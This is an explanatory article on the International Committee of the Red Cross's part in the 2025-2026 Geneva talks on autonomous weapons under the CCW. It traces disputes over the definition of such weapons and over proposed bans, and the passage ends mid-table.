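# The Red Cross at the 2025 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

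## The talks, the ICRC's role and the two deadlines

An autonomous weapon selects a target itself and applies force to it. In March and September 2025, government experts met in Geneva to draft the elements of an international instrument on such weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, with Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands as chair. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, took part as an observer. It had no say in the decisions, but it proposed wording and pressed states to finish so that a treaty could follow by 2026.

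### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon by what it does after a person activates it. Its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle, and fires when the two match. In a May 2021 background paper, the ICRC (2021) described these more simply as weapons that "fire themselves" at a time and place the user has not specifically chosen.

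A common example of an autonomous weapon is the close-in weapon system, a gun that defends a warship against missiles. A crew member switches on the automatic mode. If the radar then detects an object that moves like an incoming missile, the gun fires at it. The crew can cancel the attack, but nobody chooses that particular target beforehand.

A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence. Landmines do, and the ICRC treats them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The definition excludes drones that only steer themselves, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked, and software that only helps commanders decide.

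By the ICRC's account, armed forces are fairly cautious with autonomous weapons today. They generally use these weapons against missiles, radars, warships and other military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and an operator nearly always watches in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that this caution will not last. It wrote in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify and track targets, and that a software upgrade or a change of military doctrine would be enough to let them fire on their own.

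### The CCW and the Group's mandate

States can add protocols to the CCW, which is a framework convention. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the convention itself contains general provisions, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state can join the convention without accepting all of them. In March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) listed 128 High Contracting Parties, the states that have joined the convention. Of these, 111 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would also bind only the states that joined it.

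The High Contracting Parties decide by consensus, so one determined objection can stop a decision. A United Nations document from the committee that prepared their 2001 review conference records this practice and notes that the parties had never taken a decision by vote. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that Russia objected to the participation of observers at the annual meeting of November 2023. The meeting never confirmed its rules of procedure and held only two plenary sessions.

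The usual reason given for using such a forum is its membership. All the major military powers belong to the CCW, which is not true of some other weapons treaties, a point that in den Bosch made to diplomats in New York in May 2025 in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Rules that those powers had accepted would cover the armed forces most likely to field autonomous weapons. But any one of those powers can hold up the rules.

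The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the Group), which started work in 2017. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles and reaffirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons. IHL limits how wars are fought and protects people who do not fight or no longer fight.

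For 2023 the Group had a loose mandate to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The November 2023 meeting agreed on a firmer one, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", along with other possible measures. The elements would be building blocks for either a legally binding instrument, such as a new protocol, or a political declaration. The parties left this choice open by asking the Group to work "without prejudging its nature", a phrase acceptable both to states that wanted a treaty and to states that did not. The Group could therefore fulfil its mandate after three years of drafting without producing a treaty, or even a decision to negotiate one.

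### What an observer can do

The ICRC was founded in 1863, and the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of IHL, grew out of its work. The ICRC (2021) describes itself as impartial, neutral and independent. It protects and assists people caught up in armed conflict, and tries to prevent suffering by promoting and strengthening humanitarian law. This second task is why it attends negotiations about weapons. It has been involved in the CCW from the start, and the United Nations conference that drew up the convention had a separate rule for it.

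The rules of a related body, the annual conference on the CCW's amended protocol on mines, show what observer status involves. The United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013) allow the ICRC to take part in deliberations as an observer, in particular so that states can draw on its expertise. The secretariat distributes the ICRC's written statements to every delegation. Non-governmental organisations, by contrast, may speak only if the chair invites them and the meeting approves.

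Only High Contracting Parties take decisions. They never vote, so the ICRC's lack of a vote matters less than its inability to block a decision. It also cannot keep a sentence in a draft if no state defends it. Under its mandate, the Group was to take into account "proposals presented by High Contracting Parties", so ICRC wording carries most weight once a delegation takes it up.

On the first morning of the 2025 talks, Ireland, Brazil, Pakistan, Chile, Mexico and Switzerland all supported working from an ICRC explanation of the disputed word "lethal", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), an unofficial, machine-generated transcript. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told Defense One (2021) that many states were "likely to take their cues from the ICRC".

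The ICRC's right to speak was not fully secure. Russia's objection in 2023 had covered the ICRC along with other observers. When the 2025 session opened, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental and regional organisations kept to matters within their competence and made no accusations against states. In den Bosch took note of the condition and moved on. In *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, a preview of the session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Varella (2025) argued that Russia's stance was depriving the Group of input from civil society, academia and the ICRC.

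### The ICRC's position of 2021

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. For some years it left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it backed new legally binding rules and made three recommendations that it was still defending in 2025.

The first is to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's examples include a weapon that keeps learning while in use, so that what triggers a strike changes over time. A commander who cannot tell what will trigger the weapon cannot limit its effects as IHL requires.

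The second is to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to apply force against people, chiefly for ethical reasons and to protect civilians and surrendered or wounded fighters.

Every other autonomous weapon would stay lawful under restrictions, which the ICRC set out as a combination of limits:

- on the type of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships
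- on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
- on the situation, for instance only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on the way people and machine work together, so that someone can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

Diplomats call this combination of prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest the two-tier approach.

IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC agrees that it already prohibits some of them. But the ICRC argues that states need new rules to clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and to fill gaps, especially on ethical questions. Its then president, Peter Maurer, explained this position in a speech published by the ICRC.

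Supporters of the technology answer that machines may comply with the law better than frightened or tired soldiers do. The ICRC considers this the wrong comparison. It wrote in 2021 that humans fight in both cases, and that the difference is whether they choose the targets of their weapons. This is a good reply when a soldier could look and decide instead, but a weaker one for a ship under missile attack, where a person could hardly choose each target in time. The ICRC does not, however, propose to ban such defensive weapons.

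### The rolling text

The Group worked from a draft known as the rolling text. In den Bosch introduced it during the second session of 2024, after the first session had worked on a compilation of proposals, and he revised it during the talks. He described it as his "best guess" at a set of elements. Its general approach followed the same two tiers, as the Group considered both what an instrument should prohibit and what it should regulate. He shared the work on the text's five numbered boxes with delegates from four countries, the "Friends of the Chair".

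| Box | Subject | Who led the informal work |
|---|---|---|
| I | Working characterization: which weapons the text covers | The Chair |
| II | Application of IHL | Australia and the Philippines |
| III | Prohibitions and regulations | Brazil and Switzerland |
| IV | Further measures | Brazil and Switzerland |
| V | Responsibility and accountability | Australia and the Philippines |

Before the March session, the Chair and the Friends of the Chair held three online consultations on these boxes with High Contracting Parties, and a separate one where observers could comment on the draft.

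The Group met for ten days in 2025, from 3 to 7 March and from 1 to 5 September. On the first day the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations to refrain from general statements. He said they had held two rounds of general debate in 2024 and everyone knew the national positions. He wanted to read through the whole text by Wednesday afternoon and then return to Boxes I, III and IV on Thursday and Friday. He allowed delegations that insisted on general remarks three minutes, or five if they spoke for a group of states, and Ireland, the first speaker, began with general remarks.

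The Group owed only one report, at the end of its mandate, so it had none to negotiate in March. The request was meant to avoid leaving agreement to the last day. As the text developed, in den Bosch hoped to collect provisional consensus on particular formulations, on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". States could therefore make concessions without being held to them, but any sentence could be reopened until the whole text was agreed. After the March session, in den Bosch issued a new version, dated 12 May 2025 on the session page of UNODA (2025), which the Group took up in September.

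### Two deadlines

The two deadlines come from different requests, though people often confuse them. The earlier request came on 5 October 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric issued the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. They called on world leaders to launch negotiations of a new legally binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". They wanted a finished treaty text by then, but did not say which forum states should negotiate it in.

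The Group's mandate followed about six weeks later and was more modest. The Group had to complete its work on the set of elements "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025", and report to the Seventh Review Conference, the CCW's five-yearly review, due in 2026. In March 2025, Ireland and Pakistan both reminded delegations that they were not yet negotiating an instrument.

The appeal called for a binding instrument "by 2026", but later summaries word the deadline differently. In den Bosch said in his New York briefing that the two leaders had called for one "preferably before the end of 2025", which is the phrase from his own Group's mandate. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) gives the deadline as "by the end of 2026", and the headline of UNODA's *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023) has only "as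 soon as possible". Strictly, "by 2026" could mean before the year began, though UNODA's reading, during 2026, is more natural. The ICRC repeated "by 2026" without clarifying it when it addressed the Group in March 2024.

The gap between the two requests mattered to the ICRC. Even if the Group had finished in September 2025, states would still have had to agree to open treaty negotiations and then complete them within about fifteen months. In its statement to that same March session, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), the ICRC called the Group's timeline "long" and warned against complacency. In den Bosch accepted the matter was urgent, but he would rather take extra time over a text everyone could support than rush out one with little backing from the main military powers.

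In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric were still calling for negotiations to start. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) quoted their new statement that "Negotiations must begin now". Three months later, the Review Conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's report from Geneva, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

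## Which weapons the text should cover

Box I of the rolling text described the weapons that the rest of the text would cover. The draft that the Group opened on 3 March 2025 covered an "integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. The system had to be able to identify and/or select a target and engage (attack) it without intervention by a human user in these tasks. A second paragraph allowed the description to be changed later or certain types of weapon to be excluded. Delegations called this a working characterization because a final definition could wait for treaty negotiations.

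That afternoon, the ICRC asked the Group to keep the characterization broad enough to capture every system of concern (United Nations, *2nd Meeting*, 2025). Being in Box I would not make a weapon illegal. Under the two-tier approach, Box III would prohibit some of the weapons in Box I and restrict the others, but it would not apply to weapons that Box I left out.

Several states wanted the text to start with a narrower scope. South Korea argued that the parties had created the Group to deal with a special type of weapon, and that a broad text might cover weapons in general. Singapore thought armed forces would struggle to classify their systems. The chair, in den Bosch, answered that paragraph 1 could be broad because paragraph 2 allowed exclusions later. States that already own such weapons had to accept this with some trust, since whatever Box I covered would come under restrictions that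 nobody had yet agreed. In his May briefing in New York, in den Bosch listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points.

### The word "lethal"

The ICRC recommended deleting "lethal" throughout the text. IHL protects civilians against injury as well as death, and also protects objects, so a weapon that maims people or wrecks a water plant raises the same legal questions whether or not anyone dies.

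But the word "lethal" was in the Group's name and mandate. The United States argued that the Group had no authority to drop it without agreeing by consensus to recommend this to the High Contracting Parties. The ICRC had therefore prepared a compromise that kept the word and explained it in a separate paragraph. In the version Brazil and Sierra Leone read out, "lethal" would mean the ability to injure or kill one or more persons, or to damage, destroy or neutralize one or more objects.

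Many delegations backed this wording or called it a useful basis. On the first morning, according to the United Nations transcript, Argentina, Austria, Canada, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal and Uruguay joined Ireland, Brazil, Pakistan, Chile, Mexico and Switzerland in doing so. Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Peru and Sierra Leone did the same in the afternoon, and Germany said it was looking into the wording. Some of these delegations, including Norway and Argentina, were also open to an American alternative.

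Russia rejected the proposal. It took lethality to mean, at the very least, ending lives, and would accept including damage to people's health but not damage to objects. It added that the ICRC's definition was equivalent to deleting the word, since it could hardly imagine an autonomous weapon that did none of the things on the list. Russia's logic was right, and the definition would have had nearly the same effect as deletion, which was the ICRC's first choice.

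Singapore suggested a still narrower reading, in which lethal weapons are "weapons that are designed to kill" (Varella, 2025, *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*). Under that definition, a weapon built to destroy radars would fall outside the text even if its strike killed the crew. Norway objected that the Group would then be describing only anti-personnel systems, and cited the ICRC's point that IHL addresses more than those. India proposed that a weapon must both be designed to have a lethal effect and be used in a way that has one.

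Israel wanted to keep the word but was wary of defining it. It feared that including non-lethal force would draw the Group into law enforcement, which is outside the CCW, and that states disagreed too much about the word's meaning to agree on a definition. Brazil pointed out that if the word were left undefined, states would interpret it differently and so apply the rules unevenly.

The United States made the most specific objection, which concerned the word "neutralization". An object can be neutralized without a physical strike, so the definition could cover electronic and cyber methods. A device that jams a drone's radio link might then count as a lethal weapon. This criticism is fair, but it applies to only one word of the ICRC's definition.

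The United States instead proposed an extra paragraph, numbered "1 bis". It would define lethal force as force capable of resulting in death, and would not exclude a weapon from the characterization merely because it could be used to destroy objects or cause injury. The two proposals differ most over weapons that cannot kill. The American wording would cover a weapon able to kill even when it only destroyed a truck, but not a weapon able only to injure. The ICRC's wording would cover both.

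The ICRC called an extra paragraph "a logical solution" and asked that it also cover weapons that cannot kill but can cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and weapons that damage objects without destroying them. Austria noted that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers already deals with weapons of this kind. At the end of the discussion, in den Bosch said he had "two competing text proposals" and promised to study both.

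### Identifying a target and selecting one

The other long argument was over whether a weapon must identify, select and engage a target by itself to count as autonomous. Diplomats call requiring all three functions the cumulative approach. Canada, Finland, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and the United States favoured it. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Norway, the Philippines, Switzerland and the ICRC opposed it. The camps differed slightly from those in the argument about "lethal". Finland wanted that word removed and Canada liked the ICRC's definition of it, but both wanted to require all three functions.

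The ICRC gave "identify" and "select" separate meanings. To identify is to determine a general target profile, or a list of potential targets, and put it into the system. To select is to match a specific person or object against that profile or list, singling it out for a strike. In the ICRC's view, the text should cover a weapon even if humans have identified the type of target, as long as no human selects and engages the specific target.

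This matters for loitering munitions, which are small armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Suppose an army wants to destroy missile launchers hidden in a valley. It loads a profile of that type of launcher into a munition and sends it off. The sensors detect a lorry, which does not match the profile, and then two launchers, which do. The munition dives into one of the launchers.

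In the ICRC's terms, the staff identified the target, and the munition selected and engaged it. If the text covered only weapons that perform all three functions, it would exclude this munition, although nobody had chosen the vehicle it hit or knew where that vehicle was. Brazil warned that the same reasoning would remove almost all existing loitering munitions from the discussion, even if humans played only a perfunctory part in identification.

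Israel argued that if a weapon only had to identify and engage a target to be covered, the text would include some homing missiles. A person launches such a missile towards a specific target, and on the way the missile finds the target's exact position by recognising a certain signal. These missiles have existed for decades, and Israel saw no real issue of autonomy in them.

The ICRC's distinction deals with this case, because a person has already selected the missile's target. The ICRC likewise read the draft's "and/or" as requiring both selecting and engaging, with identifying optional. But "identify and/or select" can just as easily mean that identifying alone is enough. Israel's example was therefore a good objection to the draft's wording, though not to what the ICRC wanted from it. Austria suggested the simplest fix, dropping "identify" and returning to "select and engage", as in the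 ICRC's long-standing definition.

The United States considered "identify" essential. It argued that a system must perceive a target as a possible option before selecting it, and must be able to locate the target to engage it. In this sense, the loitering munition identifies the launcher when its sensors pick it out. The text could therefore require all three functions (identify, select and engage) and still cover the munition.

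Singapore used "identify" in yet another sense. It described a weapon that selects and engages a target but needs a human to check whether the target is friend or foe. Because a person examines the particular target before the attack, the case for calling this weapon non-autonomous is stronger than when staff only load a profile. Much of the argument was therefore between delegations that used the same word for different steps. The ICRC, Brazil and Austria had asked supporters of the cumulative approach what they meant by "identify" and which systems they wanted to exclude, which was probably the most useful request of the day.

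Some of the disagreement was about substance rather than wording. India would exclude any weapon if a human took part in, or supervised, even one of the three functions. China wanted to cover only weapons that could also learn and improve their own decisions. Pakistan warned, in what amounted to a reply to such proposals, that the Group might regulate fully autonomous systems that nobody ever builds while leaving out real weapons with autonomous targeting.

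### Separate components and the people involved

Delegates disagreed less over "integrated combination". Austria feared that if the phrase were read to mean a single physical unit, a state could avoid the rules by putting the functions in different places. The ICRC proposed "a system including one or more weapons" instead, and Sierra Leone endorsed that wording. Brazil had always understood the integration as functional, and gave the example of a ship's close-in weapon that works with the ship's separate radar. The chair confirmed that the text was meant to include such systems.

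The ICRC also defended the term "human user", as Australia did. In its view, the term covers the operator, commanders and everyone else responsible for planning, deciding upon and carrying out an attack. The United States preferred "operator". It gave the example of a weapon guarding a mountain pass, which one person deploys and activates while other troops use it by relying on it. It argued that the weapon is not autonomous just because those troops do not intervene. The United States also objected to "human" because the word might imply that weapons could have non-human users.

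Ukraine's technical expert supported "operator" for nearly the opposite reason, that an operator might in future be an artificial intelligence. Brazil and Pakistan cited this possibility as a reason to keep "human" in front of whichever noun the Group chose. A possible drawback of the ICRC's preference was that Box I covered weapons that work without a user's intervention, so the more people counted as users, the more interventions could exclude a weapon from the text.

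### From the May draft to the December draft

The chair circulated a revised Box I on 5 March, and the May version of the whole text included a paragraph on lethality. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, welcomed this paragraph in its 1 September statement, *Box I* (2025), for making clear that "lethal" did not restrict the scope of the Group's work. The coalition asked states not to narrow the characterization any further and to leave the definition to treaty negotiations.

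Box I was still in dispute that week. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revised Box I dated 3 September, additional suggestions on it dated 4 September, and the chair's further thoughts on the critical functions dated 5 September, the last day of the talks. "Critical functions" usually means identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Weeks later, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still named the definition among the main disagreements.

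UNODA's list of documents for the September session includes no ICRC statement on Box I, and none appears to have been published elsewhere, so it is unclear how the ICRC responded to that week's revisions.

The ICRC's four points from March each had a different outcome in the chair's next version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December.

| Wording | What the ICRC wanted in March 2025 | Text of 18 December 2025 |
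|---|---|---|
| "Lethal" | Delete it, or define it to include injury and harm to objects | Stays, with no definition. A weapon remains covered if its use only injures people or damages or destroys objects |
| "Identify" | Do not require the weapon to do this itself | A required function, but a human may set the parameters of the target |
| "Integrated combination" | "A system including one or more weapons" | "Functionally integrated combination" |
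| "Human user" | Keep it | "Human operator" |

The return of "identify" was a step back for the ICRC, although the ICRC still got most of what it had wanted from removing the word. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, lists the return among the December changes, so an earlier draft had already dropped the word. In exchange, the chair added sub-paragraph A, under which a weapon stays covered even though a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Loitering munitions are therefore covered again, since an operator sets these parameters by loading a launcher's profile.

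Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) warned that "identify" could still narrow the scope even with the sub-paragraph, and recommended looking at options the ICRC had raised. Brazil's concern about perfunctory human involvement also remains. If someone glances at a screen and confirms that an object is a vehicle, they have done more than set parameters, so a state could argue that the weapon did not identify the target by itself.

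On lethality, the December text is closer to the American proposal. It removes the definition and the word "neutralization", but it does mention damage to objects as well as their destruction, as the ICRC had asked in March. The new sentence concerns weapons that someone "can" use without causing loss of life, and does not make clear whether the text covers a weapon that is unable to kill.

### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 report

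The compromise characterization became paragraph 25 of the July 2026 draft report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called it "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. The ICRC proposed two substantive additions to the report, neither of them to this paragraph.

On 31 August, the chair then proposed further changes to the paragraph, according to UNODA's list of documents for 2026. A United Nations transcript shows that the next day's debate was partly about a second sentence in sub-paragraph A. This sentence excluded a weapon when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets.

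That is very close to the distinction the ICRC made in March 2025. A munition that searches a valley for anything matching a profile is covered, but a homing missile fired at a particular ship is not. The sentence also names the wider group of people the ICRC had wanted "human user" to cover.

Norway said that, in applying the exclusion to groups, it would count a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road as a specific group, because the tanks are together in space and time. It would not count three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield as one, even if the operator has singled out each fighter.

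The chair had proposed that the people involved must also determine the moment of engagement. The reason is that a person might name a target without knowing when the weapon will reach it or what will be nearby. Israel opposed the addition because it thought the essential question was who determines the target. China said that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War and that their operators cannot know the moment in advance. It argued that the condition would make many non-autonomous weapons count as autonomous. Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and the United States suggested the timing of the attack.

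Delegations also disagreed again about lethality. The chair had suggested adding "with lethal force" after "engage a target", which Israel, Japan and Greece supported. Belgium feared that this would exclude weapons with no inherent lethal capability, which had also concerned the ICRC eighteen months earlier. Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Norway preferred or could accept a Swiss proposal to write only "with force". Many delegations were happy to replace "functionally integrated" with components that "operate together", which is plainer and still allows for separate parts.

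The chair issued a revised draft on 3 September, and the Group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to a United Nations transcript of in den Bosch's later remarks to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. The ICRC had endorsed the July draft in August, before these last changes. When Turkey joined the consensus, it said it understood paragraph 25 as descriptive and "without prejudice to future understandings", according to another United Nations transcript. Sub-paragraph C allows for this, so states could reopen the characterization in any later negotiations.

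## What to prohibit, what to restrict and what humans must control

Box III of the rolling text contained the rules. In the draft the Group discussed in March 2025, the first five paragraphs were mainly prohibitions, and the sixth listed restrictions on weapons that would stay lawful. The ICRC wanted Box III to contain the bans and limits it had recommended in 2021.

The papers UNODA lists for the two 2025 sessions include no ICRC statement on Box III or on human control, and the ICRC did not speak on the morning of 4 March, when the Group began discussing Box III. The ICRC's fullest explanation from that year is a position paper it published in October and reissued with a summary in December.

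The ICRC's argument begins with a practical problem in applying IHL, which requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful. They must decide whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and what precautions they can take. Someone who aims a weapon can judge these things for one target at one moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

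States disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, because the weapon then needs no further human decision. The user must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is possible only if the number of possible outcomes is small, and much of what the ICRC proposes would limit that number.

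### Weapons with unpredictable effects

IHL already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, which a person can commit even with a lawful weapon. The ICRC applies both rules to autonomous weapons. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, they cannot direct it at a specific target, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

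The ICRC is concerned about weapons that keep learning and also about swarms, in which many machines acting together may behave in ways that nobody programmed. A commander might know only the probability of each outcome, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to limit the effects of an attack. It concludes that such complex swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

Using a simpler weapon can still break the rule on attacks. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike a certain type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could also trigger it. To avoid this, users have to know how the sensors work and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect them.

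Paragraph 4 of the March draft prohibited weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and control. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel objected that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate civilian harm from the information available, and that unforeseen harm does not in itself make an attack illegal. It feared that the draft could outlaw many existing weapons, and asked the chair to delete "anticipated", change "controlled" to "limited" and drop the phrase "in all circumstances".

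The ICRC's standard is similar to Israel's. It requires users to account for reasonably foreseeable changes and to be reasonably satisfied, though not certain, that an attack will not be indiscriminate. The two sides differed more over whether failing to anticipate effects should be prohibited in its own right.

Ireland proposed a stricter text that would ban weapons whose effects are not predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It used "traceable" to mean that records show how people designed and tested the weapon and how it came to strike a particular target, and "explainable" to mean that a person can understand why it struck that target. Belgium proposed limiting real-time machine learning in the functions that choose and attack targets.

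The United States thought paragraphs 1 and 2 stated the same prohibition twice. It suggested merging them because lawyers might conclude that the two versions meant different things.

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS follows the American suggestion almost word for word. Its first prohibition groups indiscriminate weapons with any others that are "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". The next covers weapons whose users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack. Israel therefore got two of its three changes, but the text kept the word "anticipated".

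The July 2026 draft report kept this prohibition as paragraph 32. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked states to retain it and a requirement elsewhere in the report that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It said the two provisions put the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The prohibition was the most successful of the ICRC's requests on Box III, probably because it added little to existing law.

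### Weapons that target people

The May 2025 text, the December 2025 text and the July 2026 draft report did not include a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC makes a legal argument for a ban, two arguments about where the weapons might end up, and an ethical argument.

The legal part concerns people whom IHL protects from attack, including civilians who are not taking part in the fighting and fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC argues that a target profile cannot reliably identify them, because their status depends on context and can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but not if the purpose is to help the enemy. A soldier putting a rifle down to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise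 it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as a sign of surrender and others only as a request to talk.

Stop Killer Robots (2025) made a similar case to the Group on 4 March, saying that no stable, universal profile of a "combatant" exists and that the weapons could also endanger friendly troops. The ICRC also warns that if armies use anti-personnel weapons in swarms or large numbers, the weapons might keep striking wounded people until nobody is left, which could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

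One reply is that existing law already forbids such attacks, so a ban would only add a prohibition on lawful uses, such as activating a weapon in a closed strip between two front lines where there are no civilians. But wounded and surrendering soldiers are especially likely to be there. A stronger reply is that an artillery shell cannot recognise a surrender either. The ICRC answers that the person firing the shell has chosen a target and a time, and can take account of who is there. This difference is clear for a single aimed shot but much smaller for a long bombardment of a trench.

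The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. This supports a precautionary ban but does not show that every use would be unlawful.

The ICRC also expects that police and other security forces may use such weapons once they exist. Human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whatever matches a target profile could hardly meet that test. One objection is that the CCW deals with armed conflict and need not repeat a prohibition if human rights law already contains it. Russia told the Group that delegations had discussed references to human rights law for over ten years without reaching consensus. Even if a treaty did not mention policing, a ban on developing the weapons would help keep them from police forces, because manufacturers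 would have none to sell.

Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons. A treaty would not stop people who already ignore the law, and some autonomous weapons are simple enough to build without artificial intelligence. But smaller military stocks would leave less to steal or copy. This argument also applies to anti-vehicle weapons, so it does not by itself justify singling out weapons that target people.

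In a May 2025 statement, Human Rights Watch cited cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, as evidence of misuse by states. Supporters had said that armies could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but states that had them repeatedly used them in cities and towns.

The ICRC's position paper leaves ethics aside, although ethics was a main reason for its 2021 recommendation. Stop Killer Robots put the ethical objection most fully in March, arguing that a machine cannot recognise someone as a human being or understand what it means to end a life, so a person must make that decision. In *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation*, Human Rights Watch also mentioned the loss of human dignity and the risk of biased algorithms.

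Varella reports that the United States replied at the March session that autonomous functions can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. It said that if a computer's decision on the battlefield saves lives, using the computer is more ethical than letting civilians die. It also warned against favouring "the dumb weapons of the past over the smart ones of the future".

Varella answers that people made similar promises about drones, which have caused thousands of civilian casualties. That is a reason to doubt claims of precision, but it is not direct evidence about autonomy, since people usually choose a drone's targets. The American argument is also stronger for missile defenses than for anti-personnel weapons. A gun that automatically shoots down a missile can save civilians without targeting anyone, and the ICRC would allow it. To justify autonomous anti-personnel weapons,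 the United States would have to show that a machine can choose people to attack with fewer mistakes than soldiers make. Even that would not persuade someone who objects in principle to machines choosing whom to kill.

The ICRC's own statements are in some tension here. Its position paper states that a human always makes the decision to attack, while its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, refers to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Both can be true because a person can decide to attack without deciding which people will die.

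In August 2026, the ICRC proposed adding a ban to the draft report as paragraph 35 bis. It would prohibit states in all circumstances from developing and using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any other LAWS whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC considers those mines a precedent because states first tried to restrict them, and many later banned them after seeing the harm they did to civilians.

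### Military objectives by nature

Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature. For the other kinds, the ICRC gives the examples of a hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross and a hotel where soldiers are staying. In every case, destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time.

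The ICRC wants to allow autonomous weapons to attack only the first kind of object, again because of the gap between activation and strike. Its August 2026 working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus is a military objective while they are on board, so someone might lawfully activate a weapon to look for it. If the soldiers get off and the weapon strikes an hour later, it hits a civilian bus. A tank is much less likely to change status in that hour. It also looks less like anything civilian. A target profile for trucks that soldiers have borrowed would also match the trucks of fleeing families.

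In March, in den Bosch told the Group that some delegations had objected because the military nature of an object is not fixed. Argentina asked for the clause to be deleted, saying that states do not agree on whether "military objectives by nature" is an absolute category. Their point is correct, since destroying even a tank may bring no advantage if its army has abandoned it. But the ICRC claims only that the risk is lower, which can be true even if the category is not absolute.

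A more serious difficulty is that the ICRC's rule would put the attacking side at a military disadvantage. An army could protect its ammunition from autonomous weapons by moving it in ordinary lorries instead of military vehicles, which might encourage armies to use civilian ones. The other side could still attack those lorries with weapons that a person aims. Whether that is enough depends on how often communications fail or operators have too little time, the conditions in which armies most want autonomy.

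The clause changed several times before it disappeared.

| Text | Place | Limit on targets |
|---|---|---|
| Draft discussed in March 2025 | Box III, paragraph 6C(v) | States could consider a limit to military objectives by nature, as one example |
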